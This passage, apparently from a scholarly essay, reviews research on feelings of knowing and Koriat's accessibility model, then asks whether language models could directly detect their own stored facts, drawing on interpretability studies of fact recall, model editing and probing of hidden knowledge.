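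This failure of prediction is striking, but it is weaker evidence against direct access than Kelley and Lindsay's result. Knowing a fact is different from remembering that one produced it in an experiment 20 minutes ago. When an answer comes quickly, the memory trace for the fact may well be strong while the trace for having given the answer is weak. Someone who could read the strength of the first trace perfectly would make the same mistake if they used it to predict their performance on a test of the second.

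### Does large print feel easier, or do people believe that it helps?

In *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, Rhodes and Castel (2008) showed people words in 18-point or 48-point type and asked how likely they were to remember each one. People gave higher ratings to the larger words but didn't recall more of them. They attributed the higher ratings to fluency, arguing that large words are easier to read and that people mistake ease of reading for ease of remembering. The effect disappeared when the letters within each word alternated between upper and lower case, which makes even large words awkward to read.

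But people might expect to remember large words better because they believe that large print is memorable, even if they don't find it easier to read. Koriat and Levy-Sadot distinguish between judgments that people reach deliberately, using beliefs and recalled facts, and judgments that express a feeling whose causes people may not notice. The dispute over font size is about which kind of judgment people are making.

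Mueller, Dunlosky and colleagues (2014), in *The Font-Size Effect on Judgments of Learning*, argued that people expect to remember large words better because they believe size helps memory, rather than because large words are easier to read. People in their experiments were no faster at deciding whether a string of letters was a word when the letters were large, and they didn't spend less time studying large words. They also gave higher ratings to large words when they knew only the size of the next word and hadn't yet seen it, so ease of reading couldn't have affected those ratings. People who only read a description of such an experiment also expected the larger words to be remembered better.

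Yang, Huang and Shanks (2018), in *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning*, replied that these timing tasks were not sensitive enough. Deciding whether something is a word involves several steps after seeing it, and these can hide a small difference in how fast people see it. The researchers instead used a task in which a word gradually became clearer until people could identify it. People identified large words sooner, and this difference in speed statistically accounted for part of the effect of size on their predictions.

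Both findings can be right. The predictions people made before seeing the word show that belief can produce the effect, but not that belief is the only cause once people see the word. The analysis by Yang and colleagues is correlational, because nobody varied fluency while holding size constant, so it can't establish how much fluency contributes. People may also notice that a word is easy to read and believe that such words are memorable, in which case fluency and belief work together. This distinction hardly matters for the larger dispute over direct access, since a belief about print size and a feeling of ease are both cues.

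In a meta-analysis, *Association and Dissociation between Judgments of Learning and Memory* (2022), Chang and Brainerd found that larger print improves memory a little, but raises people's predictions of what they will remember more. This weakens the case for a dissociation, which depends on font size leaving memory unchanged. Font size is therefore better evidence that people overestimate a cue's value than that they rely on a worthless cue. Reder and Ritter's altered problems are clearer evidence of relying on a worthless cue, because practising 25 + 39 doesn't teach anyone the answer to 25 × 39.

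### Could the stored answer still contribute?

These experiments rule out the view that judgments depend only on whether the answer is in memory. They don't rule out a mixture. Suppose a judgment J depends on the familiarity of the question, F, and the strength of the stored answer, S:

J = aF + bS

If an experimenter raises F while holding S constant and J rises, then a is greater than zero, but b could still have any value. To show that b is zero, the experimenter has to raise S alone and find that J doesn't change, so this half of the dissociation depends on a null result.

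In studies of failed recall, that null result is hard to interpret because people make feeling-of-knowing judgments only about answers they can't recall, and strengthening the answers changes which ones those are. Suppose recall requires a strength of 10 and a person has three unrecalled answers with strengths of 2, 8 and 9, an average of about 6.3. Generating the words adds 3 to each. The person now recalls two of them and judges only the third, which has a strength of 5. Every memory is stronger, but the average strength of the unrecalled answers has fallen, so judgments based directly on strength could stay flat or even drop. Generation improved recall in Schwartz and Metcalfe's experiments, so this could have hidden an effect on the judgments there.

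Reder's rapid judgments avoid the problem because people make them about every item before trying to recall it. The evidence these judgments provide against b is mixed. When Schunn and colleagues analysed all their problems, not only the rarely answered ones, the odds of choosing retrieval rose by about 10 per cent for each time a person had answered a problem, compared with 5 per cent for each time they had seen it. The stored answer could explain the difference, but so could familiarity with the question, because, as Schunn and colleagues point out, people pay more attention to a problem they have to solve than to one they only glance at.

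A strong memory can also influence the judgment by supplying better cues. Hertzog, Fulton and colleagues (2013), in *Recalled aspects of original encoding strategies influence episodic feelings of knowing*, had people learn unrelated word pairs by forming a mental image linking the two words and describing it aloud. When people later failed to recall a word, what they remembered about learning the pair influenced their feeling of knowing. Someone who pictured a hammer-shaped boat on a river, but now recalls only a boat with an odd shape, has good reason to think that the missing word is in memory.

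## How can judgments made from partial information be accurate?

People who can't recall an answer often recall partial information about it, and some of that information may be wrong. When Koriat was trying to recall the name "McKellar", the letters that came to mind belonged to another name. If people can't tell the right information from the wrong, it isn't obvious why their feelings of knowing should predict anything. Koriat built his accessibility model to explain both what people base these judgments on and why they are usually accurate.

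### From a failed search to a judgment

The model has three steps:

1. Search. A question starts a search of memory. Even if the search doesn't find the answer, it brings up other information, such as a few letters, part of the meaning, or an occasion when the person met the answer.
2. Judgment. The more information comes to mind, and the more easily it comes, the stronger the feeling of knowing. People can't directly check which parts are right, so wrong parts strengthen the feeling too.
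3. Test. How well the answer is stored affects whether the person later recognises it. It also affects the search, because a well-stored answer produces more correct fragments and fewer wrong ones.

According to the model, feelings of knowing are accurate because most of what people retrieve is correct. Suppose someone says "I know" whenever any answer comes to mind. If they think of answers to 10 questions out of 100 and 9 are right, their claims to know are correct nine times in ten. Someone who thinks of 80 answers and gets 40 right knows far more, but only half their claims are correct. Koriat calls the proportion of retrieved answers that are right "output-bound accuracy". The accuracy of the judgments depends on this proportion, rather than on the proportion of all questions that a person can answer.

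Earlier experiments had linked feelings of knowing to partial recall but counted only the correct parts. In a 1973 experiment that Koriat discusses, people learned strings of three letters and later had to report three letters, guessing if necessary. In 32 per cent of the cases where none of their letters was right, they said they would recognise the string. This rose to 73 per cent when two were right. Koriat objects that this doesn't explain how people could tell that their letters were right, which he sees as the main puzzle. In his own experiments, people could report as few letters as they liked, and he counted the wrong ones as well.

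### Experiments with letter strings

In the first experiment, 30 students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second per string. After each string, they named colours for about 18 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing it. They then reported any letters they remembered, rated their chance of recognising the string from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it out of eight strings. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing on a trial with any wrong letter, which probably helped keep wrong letters rare.

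| Letters reported | Average judgment | Strings recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12 |
| 1 | 21 | 53 |
| 2 | 40 | 51 |
| 3 | 64 | 70 |
| 4 | 88 | 90 |

To find out whether wrong letters contributed to people's judgments, Koriat compared trials with the same number of correct letters. When people had reported more wrong letters, their judgments were higher in 19 of 20 comparisons, but their recognition was lower in 15 of 19. On two trials, people reported four wrong letters because they had recalled the previous string, and their judgments averaged 90.

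These are correlations, so feeling that they knew a string may have made people more willing to add a letter they were unsure of. But if an accurate monitor had produced that feeling, recognition should have been better on those trials, and it was slightly worse.

Judgments still predicted recognition, with an average gamma of .55, because 89 per cent of the reported letters were correct. The total number of letters correlated .83 with the number of correct letters and .00 with the number of wrong ones. Wrong letters mostly took the place of correct ones, so they didn't raise the total. The 16 students with better recognition also made more accurate judgments (gamma = .67) than the other 14 (gamma = .40). This fits the model, in which better memory produces better fragments.

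Judgments reflected errors to some extent. When people reported three letters, their average judgment was 65 if all three were right and 55 if any was wrong. In a second experiment, with 24 students and strings of five letters, people started to report sooner when all their letters were correct. They also gave higher judgments when they had started quickly, even when the number of letters was the same (43 against 39). Speed could therefore have given them a rough indication of accuracy. People recognised somewhat more strings after a quick start, but this difference could have been due to chance. Koriat also varied how long people had to remember the strings, to test whether stronger memories make judgments more accurate. Recognition was almost identical after the two delays, 15 and 25 seconds, so the test was uninformative.

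A third experiment used meaning instead of letters. Twenty-four students learned Hebrew translations of made-up "Somali" words. When they couldn't recall a translation, they could say whether it meant something good or something bad, or abstain. They then rated their chance of recognising it. Their average rating was 50 after choosing the correct connotation, 47 after choosing the wrong one and 35 after abstaining. The ratings therefore depended far more on whether students had an impression of the meaning than on whether that impression was correct. But the ratings barely predicted recognition. Students recognised 61 per cent of the words they had rated above their own median and 57 per cent of the others. The experiment therefore supports the model's account of what judgments depend on, but it couldn't test the explanation of why they are accurate.

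### Two questions with four fragments each

Suppose someone fails to answer two questions, and each brings four fragments to mind equally easily:

| Question | Correct fragments | Wrong fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Who composed *Norma*? | Italian name; begins with B; ends in i | four syllables |
| What is the capital of Australia? | in the south-east | begins with S; two syllables; on the coast |

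If a judgment starts at 20 and rises by 15 for each fragment, both questions get 20 + (4 × 15) = 80. Suppose that on the recognition test the person picks the option that fits the most fragments. Among Bellini, Verdi, Puccini and Rossini, Bellini fits three fragments and the others fit two each, so the person gets the question right. Among Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, Sydney fits all four and Canberra only one, so the person wrongly picks Sydney, even though the two questions got the same judgment.

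The same rule can make judgments accurate, useless or misleading across a whole test. Suppose the person has failed 40 questions. Twenty of them bring up four fragments and get a judgment of 80. The other twenty bring up nothing and get 20, and on these the person guesses five right and fifteen wrong. Gamma then depends on how many of the first twenty are like the *Norma* question, with mostly correct fragments:

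| Questions like *Norma* | Pairs in the right order | Pairs in the wrong order | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 18 × 15 = 270 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 0.93 |
| 5 of 20 | 5 × 15 = 75 | 15 × 5 = 75 | 0 |
| 2 of 20 | 2 × 15 = 30 | 18 × 5 = 90 | −0.5 |

### Questions that bring the wrong answer to mind

Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this prediction with general-knowledge questions, including many that tend to attract wrong answers. In the first experiment, 36 students tried to answer 95 questions. For every question, answered or not, they rated their chance of picking the right answer from four options. They later took this multiple-choice test.

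Koriat gave each question two scores. Its accessibility was the percentage of students who gave any answer, right or wrong. Its output-bound accuracy was the percentage of those answers that were right. Fourteen students named someone as the first Roman emperor, but none said Augustus, so that question scored 39 per cent for accessibility and zero for accuracy. Only six gave an original surname for Bob Dylan, but all six said Zimmerman, so that question scored 17 per cent and 100 per cent.

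Students gave an average rating of 95 after a right answer, 84 after a wrong one and 59 when they had no answer. A wrong answer made them feel almost as sure of knowing as a right one. Accessibility also predicted judgments when students had no answer. They gave higher ratings to questions that many other students had answered, even when Koriat compared sets of questions with the same output-bound accuracy, but they didn't recognise reliably more of the answers to those questions.

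He then separated the 52 questions that drew mostly right answers from the 37 deceptive ones that drew mostly wrong answers. Gamma between judgment and recognition was .69 for the first group and −.05 for the second. For questions that a student had left unanswered, it was .50 and −.05. When students gave deceptive questions high ratings, those ratings averaged 94, but the students picked the right answer only 31 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

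The model predicts a negative correlation for deceptive questions, not just the absence of a positive one. Koriat suggests that slower judgments partly hide it, because a few students do know the right answer and have good reasons for their confidence, such as having lived in Canberra. In the second experiment, he therefore gave 30 students only five seconds per question. He also reduced the recognition test to two options, so that there was more room to score below chance. The right-answer and wrong-answer questions had nearly the same accessibility, and he added 36 questions that brought few answers of any kind. After he excluded the few questions that students managed to answer in time, the results were:

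| Answers the questions usually draw | Average judgment | Recognised (%) | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 76.1 | 73.3 | .31 |
| Mostly wrong | 76.4 | 43.9 | −.18 |
| Few of any kind | 58.7 | 45.1 | .02 |

Students felt equally sure about the first two groups, though they recognised far more answers in the first. They felt much less sure about the third group than about the second, though they did equally badly on both. For deceptive questions, 24 of the 30 students had a negative gamma, meaning they tended to do worse on the questions they felt surer about.

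Koriat used some students' answers to estimate what came to mind for others who gave no answer. To check this estimate, he gave 18 students in a third experiment 30 seconds per question to write down anything they could retrieve, such as letters, the number of syllables or similar-sounding words. When they couldn't answer, they produced about 0.38 pieces of information per question, both for questions that usually draw right answers and for those that usually draw wrong ones, and 0.17 for questions that draw few answers. The pieces were more often correct for questions that usually draw right answers.

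These amounts are small, and they didn't account for all the differences in judgment. Even when students had written nothing down, they gave higher ratings to questions that usually draw many answers. Koriat infers that people can't put all their clues into words. That is plausible, but it makes the model harder to refute, because unreported clues could explain almost any difference that reported ones don't.

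A defender of direct access might also reply that some students had stored the wrong answer. If someone firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a monitor could detect that belief and signal that an answer is in memory. The third experiment gives this reply some support: when students who had recalled no answer to a deceptive question picked the wrong option, they said 54 per cent of the time that it was the answer they had been looking for. But if the monitor detects whatever a person has stored, true or false, Hart's argument from the accuracy of feelings of knowing would be much weaker. Such a monitor also wouldn't explain people's mistakes on Reder and Ritter's altered arithmetic problems, for which they had stored neither a right nor a wrong answer.

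### Familiarity first, fragments later

Familiarity could also explain these results. Questions that draw many answers may be about more familiar things, so people might rate them higher without retrieving any fragments. Koriat's argument against this explanation is that the quality of the answers predicted how accurate the judgments would be. But judgments based on familiarity could show the same pattern if the more familiar deceptive questions also attracted the most wrong answers.

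Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that a question's familiarity affects the judgment first, and the amount of information retrieved can affect it later. If the question seems unfamiliar, people make little effort to search, so few fragments come to mind and the judgment stays low. If it seems familiar enough, they search, and the judgment then also depends on how much they find.

In one example, Israelis were asked which US state Yale University is in. Nobody answered correctly, but 42 per cent gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer had an unduly strong feeling of knowing. Yale is a familiar name, which encourages people to search their memory, and many states come to mind as possible answers.

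To separate the two cues, the researchers used a crossed design, which varies familiarity and accessibility independently. Four questions can illustrate the idea:

| | Many possible answers come to mind | Few come to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Which state is Yale in? | Who was the first head of Yale? |
| Unfamiliar name | Which state is Berea College in? | Who was the first head of Berea College? |

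If the two cues simply added together, having many possible answers would raise judgments equally in both rows. In the two-stage model, it should raise them mainly in the top row, because people who have never heard of Berea College won't bother to go through the states. Koriat and Levy-Sadot found that both cues strengthened feelings of knowing, and that accessibility did so mostly when familiarity was high. The same pattern appeared in delayed judgments but not in immediate ones, which makes sense if a search takes time.

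The order of the stages helps reconcile the accessibility model with Reder's experiments. People in her arithmetic task had less than a second to choose, probably too little time to search memory much, so they could rely mainly on familiarity. Koriat's "fast" judgments allowed five seconds, long enough for several possible answers to come to mind.

Judgments may also change as a search continues. Koriat (1993) suggests that people can have an unjustified feeling of knowing when a question immediately brings up many associations and then nothing more. If a question brings up little at first, people may say they don't know the answer and then recall it a minute later.

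### Is retrieving a fragment already access to the memory?

Someone who remembers that a composer's name begins with B has retrieved that letter from memory. Nelson, Gerler and Narens therefore counted partial recall as a form of trace access, so the accessibility model might seem to be a kind of direct-access theory.

The two differ in whether people have access to the trace itself or only to the products of a search, such as letters, images, a wrong name or a sense of ease. Let S be the strength of the trace, P the products of the search and J the judgment. In the accessibility model, the trace affects the judgment only through the products:

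S → P → J

The direct-access theory adds a second route, straight from S to J. To tell the theories apart, a researcher has to test whether J rises with S when P stays the same.

Koriat asked whether an observer who sees only the letters a person recalls could predict that person's recognition as well as the person can. In two letter-string experiments, the number of letters predicted recognition at least as well as the person's own judgment did. In the first, where he divided both judgments and letter counts into high and low, gamma with recognition was .58 for the number of letters and .55 for the judgment. In the second, the values were .56 and .47.

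That isn't quite the same as showing that judgments contain nothing beyond the letter count. Koriat also reports correlations that use the full range of scores, and these allow a rough check. In the first experiment, judgments correlated .34 with recognition and .78 with the number of letters, which itself correlated .33 with recognition. The correlation between judgment and recognition with the number of letters held constant is then

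(.34 − .33 × .78) / √((1 − .33²)(1 − .78²)) ≈ .14

The same calculation for the second experiment gives about .04. These are estimates from averages across people, but they suggest that judgments in the first experiment contained a little extra information. That information might come from how quickly letters came to mind, which is also a product of the search, but a weak signal from the trace would look the same in these data.

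People have some information about their own memories that others lack. Koriat cites the study by Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, in which people's own feelings of knowing predicted their recognition better than the average feelings of a group did. People can have this advantage without any access to the memory trace, because the fragments that come to mind are also private. For example, someone who once met a man called Bellini may think of the letter B when nobody else does.

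### Which details count?

Koriat also describes an intermediate position, target retrievability, in which people judge from the information they retrieve but are sensitive mainly to the correct part of it. The results with wrong letters and wrong connotations are evidence against this position, but later research found that correctness sometimes affects these judgments.

In *An analysis of the determinants of the feeling of knowing*, Thomas, Bulevich and Dubois (2012) compared details of appearance with details of meaning. In their first experiment, 46 students saw 60 pairs of unrelated words, such as "plateau" and "lime". For half the pairs they decided which word was more pleasant, and for the other half whether the two words were in the same font. Later they saw the first word and tried to recall the second. When they couldn't, they could say what colour the second word had been and whether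 it belonged to the same category as the first, or abstain. They then rated how likely they were to recognise it, from 1 to 10.

Thinking about pleasantness raised recognition from 52 to 73 per cent and the average rating from 2.7 to 4.8. Across this experiment and two others, the number of details people recalled affected their ratings more than whether those details were correct, as the accessibility model predicts. But when people recalled something about meaning, whether it was correct also influenced their ratings and their later recognition.

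Thomas and colleagues had found something similar in 2011, when younger adults had stronger feelings of knowing if they correctly remembered whether the missing word was positive or negative. In the experiment with made-up Somali words, however, ratings were similar whether people got the connotation right (50) or wrong (47). Koriat could make that comparison in only 21 people, so he may have missed a modest effect.

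Correct details could count for more than wrong ones even if people have no access to the memory trace. They may come to mind faster or seem more vivid. They may also support one another, as "yellow", "sour" and "fruit" fit together better than "yellow", "sour" and "furniture". The accessibility model allows for this, since Koriat expected that later in a search people would weigh the content of what they had retrieved. In the 2011 study by Thomas and colleagues, judgments were more accurate when people had unlimited time to make them, perhaps because they used the time to check the details they had retrieved.

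Quick judgments seem to involve less checking. In Koriat's five-second experiment, earlier students had given no more than three different wrong answers to some deceptive questions and four or more to others. If people noticed conflicts between possible answers, they should have felt less sure about the second group, but the average ratings were similar, at 77.5 for the first group and 78.4 for the second. Koriat's later self-consistency model does give agreement a central role, but it concerns confidence in a chosen answer. To show that people detect correctness in the trace itself, an experiment would have to find that right details produce stronger feelings of knowing than wrong details that come to mind as easily and fit together as well.

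## What would a memory trace be in a language model, and could the model read it?

Whether a language model could detect its own memory traces, as Hart's monitor was supposed to do for people, depends on what counts as a trace in a model. There are four candidates, illustrated here with a model that can say who composed *Norma*:

| Candidate | In the *Norma* example | What direct access would mean |
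|---|---|---|
| The fact's contribution to the weights | How the weights differ from those the model would have if its training text had never linked *Norma* to Bellini | Detecting this difference without recalling "Bellini" |
| The activation during recall | The activations that the question produces and that lead to "Bellini" | Later layers using those activations |
| The disposition to answer correctly | The model would say "Bellini" if someone asked | Detecting this without trying to answer |
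| Text in the context | An earlier sentence in the conversation that names the composer | Looking the sentence up |

The contribution to the weights is closest to what Hart meant, because weights last and activations don't. It is also the hardest to find.

### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part then processes each token separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that the feed-forward part works as a memory made up of many pairs of vectors. In each pair, the key matches some pattern in the text, and the value makes the words that usually follow that pattern more likely. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the formula, which without its constant terms is

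output = Σ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the hidden state, kᵢ and vᵢ are the *i*th key and value, and φ is a function such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose x is (2, 1) and there are two memories. The first has key (1, 1) and value (0, 1), and the second has key (−1, 1) and value (5, 0). The first key matches x with a strength of 2 + 1 = 3. The second key's match is −2 + 1 = −1, which φ turns into zero. The output is therefore 3 × (0, 1) + 0 × (5, 0) = (0, 3), and the layer adds this to the hidden state.

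Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed this process through two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which is followed by "Apple". They found three steps:

1. Enrichment. Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the hidden state of its last token. For "Iron Man", this hidden state came to favour words such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".
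2. Relation. Information about what the prompt asks for ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Extraction. Attention in the upper layers picks out the answer from the information about the subject.

They tested the first step by switching off the feed-forward parts of ten consecutive layers at the subject's last token. In the early layers, this removed about 88 per cent of the subject-related words from the hidden state's 50 top-ranked words, while switching off attention removed less than 30 per cent. They tested the third step by stopping the prompt's last token from using the subject's hidden states in the middle and upper layers, which cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent.

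Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average when words were ranked using the subject's hidden state. A model therefore retrieves a lot of information about a subject before it selects the answer, much as a failed search does in Koriat's accessibility model. However, reading words from an intermediate hidden state is only approximate, and attention produced the final answer in the way described for only about 68 per cent of GPT-2's prompts.

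### Where is the fact?

Researchers first tried to locate facts with causal tracing. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes its three runs, which are easiest to follow with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of":

1. Clean run. The model reads the prompt, and the researcher records its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Corrupted run. The researcher adds noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which normally makes "Seattle" much less likely.
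3. Restored run. The researcher adds the same noise but puts back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that hidden state carries information that the model needs.

The Space Needle example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which used this kind of tracing to argue that feed-forward parts in the middle layers store facts. It tested the idea by rewriting facts with a method called ROME, short for "rank-one model editing". If a weight matrix W turns the key k for the Space Needle into a value that leads to "Seattle", a small change can make it produce a new value v* that leads to another city. The simplest change of this kind is

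W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*, while multiplying it by any vector at right angles to k gives the same result as before the edit. ROME uses a version of this update that also accounts for other keys. The model still gave the edited facts when researchers rephrased the prompt, and its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that researchers could also change a fact by editing layers where causal tracing hadn't located it, so a successful edit doesn't by itself show that they found the trace and overwrote it. When they replaced one fact with another, the tracing results didn't help predict which feed-forward layer would be best to edit. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but which layer the researchers edited predicted success far better.

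The mismatch makes sense if causal tracing finds where the model holds information about a fact during recall, rather than which weights supplied it. An edit can also work by overriding information that other layers still contain, so a successful edit doesn't show that the edited weights were the trace.

More recent work suggests that several layers contribute to recalling most facts. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let selected layers process Merkel's name and gave the layers between them activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it didn't need the layers that received the Gates activations. Most facts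 required more than one layer, and the required layers often had unneeded ones between them.

For most facts, Hochman and colleagues also found a second route, another set of layers that could retrieve the fact. This set was usually longer and deeper in the network. They suggest that edits succeed by changing any step needed for retrieval, wherever the fact is stored. The model doesn't necessarily have a second copy of the fact, because the second route appeared only when the researchers interfered with normal processing, and the two routes may share weights.

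How a model stores a fact may also depend on the form of the question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B and tested each in six formats. If all formats used one stored fact, a model that could answer an open question about the capital of France should have been able to pick Paris from a list as soon as it was competent at multiple choice. In 47.9 per cent of the 1,031 testable cases, the model did not get the fact right in the new format by the expected time.

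That result alone doesn't prove separate storage. Elhelo and colleagues counted a model as competent at a format once it could reliably answer a quarter of the facts, so a single weak memory might have been enough for one format but not for a harder one. They therefore searched four other models for small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, removing such a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29 to 89 per cent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8 per cent. This is better evidence that storage is partly separate, but the search favoured sets with this property, so it doesn't show that the formats share nothing.

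This complicates the use of a recognition test in Hart's procedure. If recall and recognition draw on partly different weights in a model, the claim "I know the answer" would not refer to a single trace, and it could be right about one test and wrong about the other.

There is also evidence of something more localised. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons in early layers that respond to a particular person or thing, even when its name is misspelled, abbreviated or in another language. Suppressing such a neuron made the model fail to recall facts about that entity, and activating it was often enough to make the model recall them. The effects were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other six models tested. These findings are compatible with distributed storage, because one neuron might trigger recall of facts stored across many layers.

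Neuroscientists haven't settled what a memory trace, or engram, is in the brain either. They debate how much of it lies in the connections between nerve cells and how much in changes inside the cells. Philosophers disagree about whether remembering requires a trace at all, and about whether a trace contains a stored representation or is only a disposition to reconstruct one. Researchers studying language models can at least record and change every weight and activation.

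### Can a model inspect its own weights?

A programmer can open the file containing a model's weights and look up any number in it. The model can't do this while it is answering a question. In the feed-forward formula, the keys and values only ever multiply quantities that the prompt has produced, and the weights in the attention part work the same way. This suggests an argument against direct access:

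1. A model computes a judgment such as "I know who composed *Norma*" from its activations.
2. A stored fact can influence the judgment only by changing those activations.
3. If a prompt would produce the same activations with or without the fact, the judgment must also be the same with or without it.

In the two-memory example, the second key didn't match, so the output would have been (0, 3) whether that key's value was (5, 0) or anything else. If that value were the model's only record of a fact, no judgment computed from the output could depend on whether the fact was stored.

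The argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out the kind of direct access Hart proposed. A connection between two nerve cells also affects a person's judgment only when some activity uses it, and Hart never claimed otherwise. His theory requires only that the stored fact can cause a signal other than the recalled answer. Whether a model could have such a signal depends on how the fact affects its activations.

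Later layers might base a metamemory judgment on the strength of what the model has retrieved, but they receive only the total output. A match of 3 with the value (0, 1) gives (0, 3), and so does a match of 1 with the value (0, 3), so later layers can't distinguish a strong match with a small value from a weak match with a large one. Since only the strength of the result is available to them, they would be reading strength during retrieval, not detecting a memory without retrieving it.

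Training could also produce a marker separate from the answer itself. One memory might turn *Norma* into information that leads to "Bellini", while another turns it into a signal that the model can answer questions about *Norma*. Later layers could use that signal even if the model never retrieved "Bellini". Such a marker would resemble the computer directory in Koriat's example, and models do contain signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

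But a marker is a record separate from the stored answer. If a researcher erased the link to Bellini and left the marker alone, the model would still report knowing the answer. The marker would be a cue that usually accompanies the fact. Someone could still call this direct access if the marker and the fact always occurred together in ordinary use, but cue-based theories describe it better because the marker can be systematically wrong.

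A model also cannot get around the limit by reasoning for longer, because each new token requires another calculation of the same kind. Longer reasoning does let the model write down possible answers and judge how good they seem, which is close to what Koriat thinks people do. A model with the right tools could also run a program on a copy of its own weights, but it would then be studying itself as an outside researcher would.

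A language model routinely has direct access to its activations during recall, since each layer works on the hidden states that the previous layer produced. But these activations are a poor candidate for the memory trace, because they exist only while the model is processing the question and correspond to what comes to mind during a search rather than to what memory contained beforehand.

### Answers that models store but don't produce

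The third candidate avoids the problem of location because it defines storage by what the model would do. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use such a definition in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They gave 13 models the text of a Wikipedia article up to a particular fact, such as the venue of the band Oasis's first gig. They counted the fact as encoded if the model usually either completed the passage correctly or correctly answered a question about the fact added to the end of the passage. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four questions correctly without the passage. For the Oasis fact, two of these questions asked where the band first played, and the other two asked which band played its first gig at that club.

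GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the 2,150 facts. Without writing out reasoning first, they failed to meet the standard for knowing on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. They failed more often on obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited articles and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited, but it could directly recall 63.3 per cent of the encoded facts in the first group and 84.6 per cent in the second.

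Reasoning first let models designed for it correctly answer questions about 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models recall what they have already stored, and compare this to someone resolving a tip-of-the-tongue state by thinking about related things.

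The definitions account for part of the gap between encoding and knowing. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, independently. It would encode 99 per cent of facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only about 66 per cent (0.9⁴), even though the tests were equally hard. The results for obscure facts and for reasoning are harder to explain this way. A passage of about 100 words may also help a model guess an answer it hasn't stored, though the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

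If storage is a disposition, it isn't clear what detecting it directly would mean, because a disposition has no particular location in the network where a monitor could find it. A model can try to answer, which is retrieval, or predict whether it would answer correctly from signs that usually accompany success, which is inference. Neither is direct detection without retrieval. Something in the weights must produce the disposition, but detecting that raises the same difficulties as the first candidate.

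#### Hidden knowledge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's activations contain more knowledge than its answers do. They paired right and wrong answers to a question and defined how well the model knows the fact as the proportion of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score can be the probability that the model would generate the answer, the probability that it would reply "True" when asked if the answer is correct, or the output of a probe trained on its hidden states.

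One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
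| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The probe's score for knowledge was higher than that of the best method using output probabilities, by 14 per cent for Llama, 57 per cent for Gemma and an average of 40 per cent across the three models. For about 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

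The question's topic can't explain this, because both answers in each pair are to the same question. A probe could still use general plausibility, such as by learning that a French name is a good guess for the author of a French novel. That would be a kind of knowledge, but not a stored record of who wrote the book.

The probe is the nearest thing here to Hart's monitor, but it examines the question together with a proposed answer, so it resembles a recognition test more than a feeling of knowing. As with any probe, its success also doesn't show that the model uses the same information. The "True" scores are better evidence of what the model can use, since they come from its own output. They beat the probabilities of generating an answer in every comparison, so these models, like people, could recognise more answers than they could produce.

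#### Supplying the first token

Brown and McNeill's participants could often report the first letter of a word they couldn't recall. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) instead supplied the start of the answer. When one of 16 open models got a question wrong, they gave it the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. They excluded single-token answers because the hint would have been the whole answer.

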